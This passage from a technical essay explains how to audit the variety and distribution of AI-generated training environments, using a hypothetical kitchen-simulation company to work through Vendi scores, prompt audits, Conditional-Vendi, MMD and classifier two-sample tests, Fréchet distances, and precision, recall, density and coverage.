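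A language model also sorted the environments into 13 subjects. Mathematics made up 30%, physics 20%, medicine 11% and chemistry 10%. A batch of 24 environments covered 8.4 subjects on average. Batches drawn at random from the whole run would average almost exactly the same number, assuming the seven smallest subjects were equally common, so a typical batch was about as mixed as the run as a whole.

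The team then tested whether the environments changed during training. They removed cases where the designer had reused a document and trained a simple classifier to tell the first half of the run from the second. Its AUC was 0.551, barely better than chance, with a spread of 0.024 across five tests. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen late environment higher than a randomly chosen early one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

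Removing the documents made the largest difference. The team compared four runs by dividing each draw's Vendi score by its number of environments, and repeated the analysis with an embedding based on word frequencies.

| Run | Environments | Score per environment, neural embedding | Score per environment, word-based embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3,310 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| No memory | 3,746 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
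| No memory, designer not trained | 4,929 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| No documents | 866 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A ratio of 0.68 means 68 effectively distinct environments in every 100, compared with 4 in every 100 without the documents. At one point the run without documents produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. That run's score for batches of 24 started at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 around step 100 and then fell to about 2. The agent did best on outside benchmarks at step 111, near that peak.

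Results from both embeddings support the conclusion that the documents kept the environments varied, but the smaller differences depend on which embedding is used. The run with an untrained designer and no memory ranks first with the neural embedding and third with the word-based one. That run also shows why variety should not be treated as a measure of training value, since its agent averaged 40.5 on eight benchmarks, down from the model's 50.2 before any of this training. Whether the worlds train a variety of abilities is a separate question.

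### A flat score near the ceiling

A batch of 24 can't score above 24, so a steady score of 21 is weak evidence of breadth across thousands of types. By the estimates in the earlier table, narrowing from 10,000 equally common types to 1,000 would lower such a batch's order-2 score by only about half a point. SPADE used the original version of the score, which has the same ceiling. Scoring all 3,310 environments together would raise the ceiling only to 384, because the embedding has 384 dimensions.

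The ratios in the table of runs are also hard to compare with those from other studies, because the paper doesn't state how many environments each draw contained. The ratio tends to fall as draws get larger. Batches of 24 with a score of 21 have a ratio of about 0.87, so the 0.68 presumably comes from larger draws. An auditor who calculated 0.75 for another generator couldn't conclude that it was more varied without knowing that the draws were the same size.

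The practical ceiling of 21.3 came from SPADE's own environments, so the audit can show that individual steps were nearly as varied as the whole run, but not that the run was broad by any outside standard. Showing breadth would require a reference sample and a score that uses one. The audit also covers the designer's output under only one set of prompts and documents, and a different collection of documents could produce a very different mix.

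### Which differences the embedding counts

Other measurements in the same paper show that SPADE's environments changed clearly during training, even though the classifier's near-chance result suggests that they stayed the same. The share of physics environments that printed the governing formula in their opening text fell from 25% early in the run to 5% by the end, so the agent had to work out more for itself. The average number of distinct reward levels per environment rose from 3.7 to 5.8. These changes matter to a learning agent but had little effect on the embeddings, which mostly reflect subject matter.

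Truncated input may be part of the explanation. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 reads only the first 256 word fragments of its input, while SPADE's programs average about 320 lines. If the team embedded whole programs with that setting, most of the code had no effect on the embeddings. The word-based embedding has no such limit, so its agreement about the documents is more reassuring.

The score can change considerably depending on how much of each item the analyst embeds. For the 73 websites in *One Tool, One Taste?*, the order-2 score was 12.0 with the full page and 16.3 with only the top of it. When the study sorted the sites into six types and separately counted any that didn't fit, the effective number was 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula. An auditor who switches from embedding whole kitchen videos to embedding only their first frames should expect similar changes, in either direction.

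For code, comparing embeddings can give the opposite result from comparing what the programs do. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They ran the programs on test inputs and treated two as equivalent if all their outputs matched. Models trained on human preferences looked less diverse than the original models by embedding, but more diverse by behavior. Variety among broken programs doesn't count toward the behavioral measure, and the original models wrote many more broken programs. Among working programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than models trained on example answers.

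The same test would also work for worlds made of code. An auditor could send identical actions to every generated shop and compare the responses, counting two shops as one if they behave the same but use different variable names. The auditor should report the number of worlds that crash separately, because otherwise an increase in reliability could be mistaken for an increase in variety.

The choice of score matters. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 measures ranked sets of 10,000 items in the right order of diversity. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how different the categories were, changing one at a time. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average correlation with the correct order was 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Every measure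 that responded strongly to one kind of change also responded to at least one other. A higher Vendi score could therefore mean that a generator makes more types of world, or that it makes the same types more evenly.

Su and colleagues advise against using the most popular measure, the average distance between pairs of samples, which SPADE reports alongside the Vendi score. If all types are equally common and completely different, this average is about 0.99 for 100 types and 0.999 for 1,000, so a tenfold increase in types barely changes it. In the benchmark, the measure's performance also depended on the embedding. It was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness with one network, and reasonable at both with another. An embedding designed to capture writing style failed to measure variety in meaning.

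The company can check an embedding before relying on it. It could make pairs of kitchens that differ only in wallpaper and other pairs that differ only in the type of stove, then compare how far apart the embedding places the kitchens in each pair. If changing the wallpaper produces a larger distance than changing the stove, a high diversity score may mostly reflect decoration.

### Types more common in one generator than another

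Two generators can have the same diversity score and produce entirely different worlds. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) introduces KEN, a method for finding the types of sample that one generator produces more often than a reference does. The analyst picks a ratio $\eta$, such as 2 to look for types more than twice as common as in the reference.

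KEN represents each set of outputs by a covariance matrix, which summarizes the directions in which the embeddings lie and how much of the sample lies along each. It then subtracts $\eta$ times the reference's matrix from the generator's and looks for positive eigenvalues. In the simplest case, where types have nothing in common, type $i$ has the eigenvalue

$$p_i - \eta\, q_i$$

where $p_i$ is its share of the generator's output and $q_i$ its share of the reference.

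Suppose galley kitchens make up 12% of one generator's output and 3% of another's. With $\eta = 2$, the eigenvalue is $0.12 - 2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$, so the method flags them. Farmhouse kitchens at 10% and 8% give $0.10 - 2 \times 0.08 = -0.06$, so the method doesn't flag them. For each positive eigenvalue, the analyst looks at the worlds that lie furthest along the matching direction and works out what they share.

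With the usual Gaussian similarity, the calculation needs a table with a row and a column for every world in both samples, or 400 million entries for two samples of 10,000. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster successor, FINC, which approximates the similarity function with waves of randomly chosen frequencies, called random Fourier features. The size of the table then depends on the number of frequencies rather than the number of worlds, and 1,000 frequencies would need about 4 million entries.

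Both papers demonstrate their methods on images, so the first frames of generated worlds would be the easiest place to start. Any type that KEN or FINC flags needs to be counted again in new samples, since a search through many directions will turn up some differences by chance. The company could draw another 1,000 kitchens from each generator and have people count the galley kitchens.

A person still has to name what the flagged images have in common. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) presents CompCon, which instead searches for describable visual attributes and the prompts that bring them out. It found, for example, that the image generator PixArt tends to add wet streets when a prompt mentions loneliness. *PromptSplit* adapts the covariance approach to find the categories of prompts on which two generators differ. Conditional-Vendi, a relative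 of the Vendi score, separates the variety that comes from the prompts from the variety the generator adds.

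## What an audit of prompts reveals about the worlds

A developer could study its prompts instead of its worlds, since prompts are short and quick to read. If the kitchen company's prompts average 20 words, 10,000 of them contain 200,000 words, which a program can search for "gas stove" in about a second. The company can log every prompt it sends, so its counts have no sampling error. It can also rewrite its prompts at any time, even if someone else owns the generator.

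Counting prompts would describe the worlds exactly if the generator produced whatever each prompt asked for, and if each prompt specified every feature that matters. With $\pi(x)$ again as the probability of prompt $x$, the share of worlds with a feature would then be

$$P(\text{feature}) = \sum_{x\ \text{asks for it}} \pi(x)$$

In its prompts, the company asks only for a modern apartment kitchen or a farmhouse kitchen, and never mentions a stove. An auditor who read only the prompts would not learn that 25% of the kitchens have a gas stove.

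### Requests that fail

Generators often fail to produce what a prompt asks for, especially when the prompt says what to leave out. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked four image models for beds without blankets or pillows, and the models tended to draw the bedding anyway. Most of the models also had trouble with "open" and "closed". One drew birds with closed wings when the prompt just mentioned a bird, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. When a model behaves this way, a rise in requests for a feature isn't evidence that the feature became more common in its output.

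The same prompt can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reran 160 time-related prompts with three random seeds, the numbers that set a generator's random choices. The failure rate varied from 43% to 53% across seeds, and more than a third of the prompts succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

Unfamiliar words cause a different problem, because an image model returns a picture even if it can't interpret the prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) found that the image generator Midjourney sometimes returns nearly the same picture for many unrelated prompts, and confirmed the pattern in an analysis of more than 750,000 images. A list of prompts full of exotic terms could therefore look diverse but produce much the same world repeatedly.

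### Details the prompt leaves out

Even a generator that follows every instruction has to fill in whatever the prompt omits. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls these additions attribute hallucination. In two of its examples, the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always produce a tall, white, tiered cake.

Teotia and colleagues measured such defaults by comparing vague prompts with specific ones. They took captions of everyday objects, removed the visual details to make the vague prompts, and added one detail at a time, such as a color or a material, to make the specific ones. A vision-language model scored how strongly each detail appeared in the generated images. With vague prompts, all four models mostly drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, though some could draw military planes, glass tables and flying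 birds well when the prompt specified them.

The two larger models were better than the smallest at producing requested details, but their defaults were less varied. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because there were only four models and they also differed in their training. It does suggest that a model can get better at following prompts without producing more varied results from vague ones.

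Language models, which write the code for symbolic worlds, have strong defaults too. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data. Only 3.8% of the stories in the later stages of its training contained any of those 11 words, so an auditor who had read them would not have predicted how often the model writes about lighthouses.

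Training data predicted a model's default output better in one of Teotia and colleagues' tests, where the balance of details in the training images had a correlation of 0.85 with that in the output. But flying birds rarely appeared by default, even though they were fairly common in the training images.

The amount of repetition researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that answers to the same prompt have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded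 it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues then labeled the ideas directly. In 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, although time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried. An auditor who uses embeddings to compare kitchens from one prompt has the same problem, because any two kitchens will look somewhat alike. The auditor can likewise label the kitchens' features and count them.

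Small changes to a prompt can greatly increase the variety of a model's outputs. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random color 1,000 times and got 33 different answers. They then told it to list 100 colors and print the one at a given position, changing only the position each time, and got 383 different colors. This second method used at most 100 different prompts, identical except for one number, so a diversity score for the prompts would have been close to its minimum.

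Some users already write prompts to counteract defaults. A sample prompt on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page for turning a picture of a city street into a world includes the instruction "Not all cars should be taxis."

### Steps between the prompt and the world

The text a user types may differ from the text the generator receives. According to the Genie 4 page, Gemini "works behind the scenes to interpret prompts". If a language model turns prompt $x$ into a fuller description $r$ with probability $R(r \mid x)$, and the generator turns that description into world $w$ with probability $D(w \mid r)$, then

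$$G(w \mid x) = \sum_r R(r \mid x)\, D(w \mid r)$$

The kitchen company knows the prompt $x$, but the stove may first appear in the rewritten prompt $r$. The rewriting can also vary between attempts. *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional expression in generated video, submitted the same prompts in three batches, and the expanded versions differed from batch to batch. A generator's developer can solve this problem by logging the expanded prompts, but outside auditors may not have access to them.

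Adding the seed to the log doesn't always make a world reproducible. *Motion Without State* (2026) switched off prompt rewriting in all nine video models it tested, yet two closed models still gave unrepeatable results. Seedance ignored the seed, and Wan 3.0 produced different videos from the same seed. An auditor who wants to re-examine worlds from such a model has to save the videos.

An image may also come between the text and the world. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* explains that Project Genie, the public interface, draws a preview for each text prompt, and that this preview influences how the world looks. According to Google's *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, a separate image model, Nano Banana Pro, made the previews. Users can also supply their own images. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, one of Genie's developers recommends starting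 with an image and some text. A log of the text in such a prompt covers only part of the input.

That image can account for most of the variety. Hassan, Van Delft and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Video Generation*, had an image model generate the first frame and a video model animate it. They made 25 videos per prompt and scored their diversity. With the smaller of two video models, the score was 0.539 when each video had a new first frame and 0.240 when all 25 shared one. With the larger model, it fell from 0.513 to 0.348. The score mainly measures the scene's appearance, so it probably underestimates variety in motion. Even so, a company using a similar process would probably learn more about its kitchens from the preview images than from the prompts.

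Other settings change the output while the prompts stay the same. One is guidance scale, which controls how strongly a generator steers its output toward the prompt. When Teotia and colleagues raised it from 2 to 7.5 in one model, requested details appeared more reliably but the defaults became less varied. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), prompts whose images split almost evenly between two kinds at a low guidance scale produced more of one kind at higher scales.

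Distillation, in which developers train a fast model to imitate a slower one, can also make output less diverse. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compared a video model with a distilled version on the same 320 prompts. The original had a diversity score of 0.50 and the distilled version 0.34. A developer that switched to the distilled version would see no difference in its prompt log.

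### Prompts and actions during a run

A world can also change after it starts. Genie 4 accepts live prompts, so someone can add a child to the kitchen halfway through a run. In a robotics experiment that Google DeepMind describes, Gemini 4 Argon planned a task and sent each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the simulation was running. An audit of prompts before the run could not have included those captions because they didn't exist yet.

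The agent's actions determine which parts of the world appear and what happens in them. The company could log the actions too, but the record would no longer be short. At one action per frame and Genie 3's 24 frames per second, one-minute rollouts in 10,000 kitchens would add 14.4 million actions. Even with that log, the company couldn't explain details that drift as a simulation goes on.

### Conditional-Vendi

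The Vendi score measures the total variety in a sample. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) splits this variety into a part due to the prompts and a part due to the model. The analyst calculates one matrix of similarities between the worlds, $K_X$, and another between their prompts, $K_T$. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a third matrix, $K_X \odot K_T$, in which two samples count as similar only if both their worlds and their prompts are similar.

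Write $H(M)$ for the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix $M$, as in the original Vendi score. For $n$ samples, the part due to the model is

$$\text{Conditional-Vendi} = \exp\left[H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_T\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_T\right)\right]$$

and the part due to the prompts is

$$\text{Information-Vendi} = \exp\left[H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X\right) + H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_T\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_T\right)\right]$$

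When the two are multiplied, the extra terms cancel and leave the ordinary Vendi score.

Suppose the company sends the prompts A, A, B, B, where A and B have nothing in common. The matrix $K_T/4$ has two nonzero eigenvalues, each 1/2, so its entropy is $\log 2$. If the model returns the kitchens x, x, y, y, their similarity matrix equals the prompts' matrix, and so does the product of the two. Conditional-Vendi is then $\exp(\log 2 - \log 2)$, or 1, which means the model added no variety.

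If the kitchens are x, y, x, y instead, no two samples match in both prompt and world. The product matrix divided by 4 has four eigenvalues of 1/4 and an entropy of $\log 4$, so Conditional-Vendi is $\exp(\log 4 - \log 2)$, or 2.

| Kitchens from prompts A, A, B, B | Vendi | Part due to prompts | Part due to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x, y, y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x, y, x, y | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scores don't measure whether the kitchens match their prompts. If A specifies gas and B specifies electric, a generator that always swaps the two gets the same scores as one that always follows the prompts.

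Jalali and colleagues tested Conditional-Vendi by having Stable Diffusion XL generate images of up to ten animal species. Some prompts just mentioned "an animal", and others named the species. The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of species in both cases. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly only when the prompts left the species open, as it should, because the variety in species then came from the model rather than the prompts.

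In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o write 10,000 prompts and gave them to the image model PixArt-α. Conditional-Vendi was 82.81 for prompts about dogs and 21.29 for prompts about airplanes. Part of this gap may come from the embedding, which might distinguish breeds of dog more finely than types of airplane. For stories by Llama 2, the score rose from 45.38 to 49.60 as the researchers raised the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random.

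The method needs large samples: in the convergence tests, the full score had not converged at 25,000 samples. A truncated version, which uses only the largest eigenvalues, converged before 15,000. The company's 10,000 kitchens might therefore be too few.

The method can also underestimate how much diversity comes from the model. Jalali and colleagues point out that it needs some of the prompts to be similar, though it doesn't need several outputs per prompt. If the four prompts in the example had nothing in common, Conditional-Vendi would be 1 for any set of kitchens, and the method would attribute to the prompts differences that the model had produced at random.

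### Several worlds from each prompt

A prompt audit can establish what the company asked for, how often, and whether the requests changed between training runs. It is very good at finding omissions. If the designers want a child in 5% of kitchens and no prompt mentions one, they can fix the prompts before generating any worlds. The model might still add children without being prompted, so the designers have to inspect the generated kitchens to find out whether it does.

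Generating several worlds from each prompt shows how much the prompt determines. In the company's example, gas stoves appear in 10% of apartment kitchens and 60% of farmhouse kitchens. The variance of a feature that is either present or absent is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.1875 for the overall share of 25%. The average variance within each prompt, weighted by the prompt's share of the kitchens, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24, or 0.135. The remaining 0.0525 is the variance between prompts, so the choice of prompt accounts for 28% of the variation and the generator for the other 72%.

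Repeating prompts makes the estimate of the overall share less precise. Suppose the company switches to thousands of different prompts, with the same variation between and within prompts. If it draws one kitchen from each of 10,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error for the share with gas stoves is about 0.8 percentage points. With ten kitchens from each of 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.6 points, because kitchens from the same prompt tend to be alike. The company could draw 8,000 kitchens from separate prompts to estimate the overall share, and draw the other 2,000 as ten from each of 200 prompts to look for defaults.

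## Statistical comparison with an intended task distribution

Knowing how often a generator produces gas stoves helps the kitchen company only if it also knows how often the robot will encounter one. Designers can rarely write the intended distribution, $Q$, as a formula, so an auditor compares the generated worlds with a reference sample, a set of cases chosen to represent $Q$. The company could record 1,000 real kitchens. A developer of office agents could collect logs of what people ask such agents to do, or have experts write typical tasks.

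### Gaps in the reference sample

Each of these sources leaves things out. Families who let a company film their kitchens may well have tidier kitchens than families who refuse. Usage records cover only the people who already use a product. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) found that the AI agent skills people had shared on GitHub spanned nearly the full range of occupations but came mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters.

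Researchers who study office work often start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept 2,131 of its 18,796 task statements, selecting tasks that people do on a computer more than once a month. That filter suits a study of everyday work, but it removes rare tasks, such as those done once a year, which an auditor may care about most. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used the same filter.

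The intended distribution also doesn't have to match real frequencies. The company may want a child in 5% of its training kitchens even if children appear in 1% of the recorded ones. It can give the recorded kitchens with children more weight, but this won't work if the cameras never recorded a child.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with US employment. They used a language model to match the tasks to O\*NET's categories. Most of the tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although people do 88% of management work and 70% of legal work digitally. An auditor could compare a set of generated office environments with employment in the same way, although these benchmarks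 did not come from a generator.

The result depends partly on the reference, which changes if occupations are weighted by total pay instead of employment. It also depends on sampling. Wang and colleagues analyzed only 10,288 of the tasks, usually about 300 from each large benchmark, so the 12,251 tasks in WebShop counted about as much as the 300 in OfficeBench. When they checked 90 examples by hand, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time. An error rate of about 10% could not produce the huge surplus of programming tasks, but it makes a figure as small as 0.3% quite uncertain.

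### Maximum mean discrepancy

Given a reference sample, the auditor can run a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis that $P = Q$ if the samples differ more than chance would explain. The significance level, often 5%, is the risk the auditor accepts of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference.

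Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, introduced a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a similarity function $k$, also called a kernel, and compares similarities within each sample to similarities across the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two generated worlds, $y$ and $y'$ are two reference worlds, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws. Suppose two kitchens have a similarity of 1 if their stoves use the same fuel and 0 otherwise. Gas stoves appear in 25% of the generated kitchens and 40% of the recorded kitchens used as the reference. Two generated kitchens match with probability 0.625, two recorded kitchens with probability 0.52, and a generated and a recorded kitchen with probability 0.55. The squared MMD is 0.625 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.55,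 or 0.045.

A permutation test shows whether 0.045 is large. The company pools 1,000 generated and 1,000 recorded kitchens, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of 1,000 and recalculates the MMD. It repeats this 999 times. The p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

In this example, the shuffled values would rarely exceed 0.005, so the p-value would be 1/1,000 and the company would reject the null hypothesis. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that shuffling the labels doesn't change the distribution of the result if both samples come from the same distribution. The test therefore keeps its false alarm rate at any sample size and doesn't need a formula for how the MMD varies by chance.

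The method also helps locate the difference. For any kitchen, the company can take its average similarity to the generated sample and subtract its average similarity to the recorded one. Gretton and colleagues call this the witness function. The generator overproduces the kinds of kitchen with the highest values and underproduces those with the lowest.

In practice the similarity would come from embeddings, often through a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. With some other kernels, it can be zero even when the distributions differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

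Without assumptions about how the generator's distribution differs from the intended distribution $Q$, no test can guarantee detecting the difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues proved this with a construction that could describe a real generator. Suppose a generator stores one million kitchens drawn from $Q$ and returns one of them at random each time. If the company draws 1,000 kitchens, there is about a 61% chance that none repeats. A sample without repeats looks like 1,000 fresh draws from $Q$, so no test could use it to reveal that the generator has a fixed stock.

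### The classifier test

An auditor can also train a classifier to tell generated worlds from reference worlds. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The auditor labels equal numbers of both, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy on $n$ test worlds should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 1,000 test worlds, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

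In one experiment, a small neural network was used to tell apart machine learning papers from different fields. With 394 test papers, it detected the difference between Bayesian and neuroscience papers in essentially every trial. When both groups consisted of Bayesian papers, it wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes two drawbacks of such classifier-based tests. The examples used to train the classifier can't also be used to measure its accuracy, and scoring each answer as right or wrong makes the test less sensitive.

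The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ determines how well any classifier can do. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all types:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

For stoves, the distance is 0.15 and the best accuracy is 57.5%. A classifier reaches it by labeling every gas kitchen as recorded and every electric one as generated, which is right for 40% of the recorded kitchens and 75% of the generated ones. If the accuracy exceeds one half by $\epsilon$, the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives even odds of detection at the 5% level when

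$$n = \left(\frac{1.645}{2\epsilon}\right)^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.075$, this comes to about 120 test kitchens.

A rare mismatch is much harder to detect. Suppose the generated kitchens match the intended ones except that 0.1% have a fire burning on the floor, which no recorded kitchen has. The total variation distance is 0.001, so even a perfect classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the formula gives about 2.7 million test kitchens for a 50% chance of detecting the mismatch. In a test that large, the fires would add about 1,350 correct answers to the 1.35 million expected by chance, while random variation in the total is typically about 820.

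Looking at the kitchens directly would take far less work. About 3,000 draws from the generator give a 95% chance of at least one fire, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 5%. But this finds the problem only if a person or a program recognizes it, and someone counting gas stoves might miss it. The classifier can help if the company ignores its overall accuracy and inspects the kitchens it rates most likely to be generated. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend reading individual predictions this way. The classifier would still have to learn about fires from its training data, and 10,000 generated kitchens would contain only about ten fires.

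The classifier may also tell real videos from generated ones by their sharpness and compression, so it could reach almost 100% accuracy even if the mix of kitchens were perfect. The company can avoid this by giving it only the kitchens' labels, such as stove type and aisle width, as long as the labeling software is equally reliable on both kinds of video. SPADE's comparison of early and late environments largely avoided this problem because the same system wrote both sets.

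### Fréchet distances

Researchers who compare image generators most often report the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. They embed both samples with a network called Inception, summarize each by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread of each feature and how the features vary together), and calculate

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

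$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If recorded aisles average 1.0 meters with a standard deviation of 0.2, and generated ones average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. With many features, it's harder to tell what raised the score. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) splits the distance into shares for different directions in the embedding, and the shares add up exactly to the total.

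The distance detects differences in the average and spread of two distributions, but no other differences. Suppose half of the generated aisles are 0.8 meters wide and half are 1.2 meters, while the recorded widths follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 meters and a standard deviation of 0.2. Both samples have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance is zero even though the generator never makes an aisle of average width.

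Small samples inflate the score. The Inception embedding has 2,048 features, and *MIND* (2026) explains that the covariance estimate breaks down unless the sample is at least about that large, which is why researchers usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images. Sampling error in the means also adds to the score. If the features were independent with a variance of 1, the difference in means alone would contribute about 4.1 to the expected distance between two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution. The size of the error also depends on the generator, so comparing two models at the same sample size can still rank them in the wrong order, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026).

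With only 1,000 recorded kitchens, the company would do better with a kernel distance. *M3-Score* (2026) recommends one, KID, over FID for small medical datasets because KID's estimate doesn't have FID's small-sample bias. KID is a version of the MMD that uses Inception embeddings and a polynomial kernel.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A single distance can't distinguish a generator that makes strange worlds from one that leaves out ordinary ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compares two pairs of measures that separate these failures. To calculate precision, the auditor draws a sphere around the embedding of each reference world, just large enough to reach its $h$th nearest neighbor in the reference sample. Precision is the share of generated worlds that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share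 of reference worlds that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated worlds.

Outliers distort both measures. If the company accidentally recorded one restaurant kitchen, that kitchen's nearest neighbors would be far away and its sphere would be huge. Any odd generated kitchen inside that sphere would count as precise. Density reduces this problem by counting how many reference spheres contain each generated world, then dividing the average by $h$. In one of Naeem and colleagues' illustrations, an outlier raises precision to 100% while density stays at 60%.

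Coverage, in their definition, is the share of reference spheres that contain at least one generated world. Unlike recall, it doesn't rely on spheres around strange generated worlds. If the two distributions are identical, with $N$ reference worlds and $M$ generated ones, the expected coverage is

$$1 - \frac{(N-1)\cdots(N-h)}{(M+N-1)\cdots(M+N-h)}$$

With 1,000 of each and $h = 5$, this is about 0.969, so even a perfect generator wouldn't be expected to score 1.

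The same formula shows that these measures reveal little about proportions. If only 1,000 of the company's 10,000 generated kitchens resemble the recorded ones, coverage will still be about 0.969, as long as those 1,000 have the right mix. Density would fall to about 0.1, showing that most of the generated kitchens don't resemble the recorded ones. But density may not fall at all if the generator makes the right types of kitchen in the wrong proportions. If 25% of the generated kitchens had gas stoves instead of 40%, and gas and electric kitchens were well apart in the embedding, density would stay near 1 and coverage would fall only from 0.969 to 0.955. A good classifier would need only about 120 test kitchens to have a 50% chance of detecting the same shortfall.

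| Mismatch | Measures that respond | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Many worlds unlike any in the reference | Precision, density | Recall, coverage |
| Common reference types that the generator never makes | Recall, coverage | Precision, density |
| Right types in the wrong proportions | MMD, classifier test | Precision, recall, density, coverage |
| Same mean and spread, different shape | MMD with a Gaussian kernel, classifier test | Fréchet distance |
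| One type with a probability of 0.1% | None reliably at ordinary sample sizes | All of them |

The table relies on two assumptions, that the embedding preserves the difference and that the measures work as intended. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested the second assumption on six measures of fidelity (how realistic the outputs are), including precision and density, and six of diversity, including recall and coverage. The tests used simple artificial distributions where it was roughly known how each measure should behave. In one check, the generator gradually dropped nine of ten clusters. In another, the two distributions differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others.

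All twelve measures failed many checks. Fourteen of the checks tested whether a measure did its basic job. The best fidelity measure passed nine of these and the best diversity measure passed seven, while density passed eight and coverage passed five. No measure passed the check in which the data differed in only one dimension, because the matching dimensions hid the difference. An auditor using these measures may therefore miss kitchens that are ordinary except for one dangerous feature. Every measure also changed with the size of the dataset, and many were still changing at around 10,000 items.

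Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Real data may look nothing like their toy distributions, but they argue that a measure that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. Still, comparing two versions of a generator against the same reference, with the same sample sizes, is more defensible than setting a pass mark. The company can also split its recorded kitchens in half and compare the halves, which shows roughly what score a perfect generator would get at that sample size.

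### How many worlds a comparison needs

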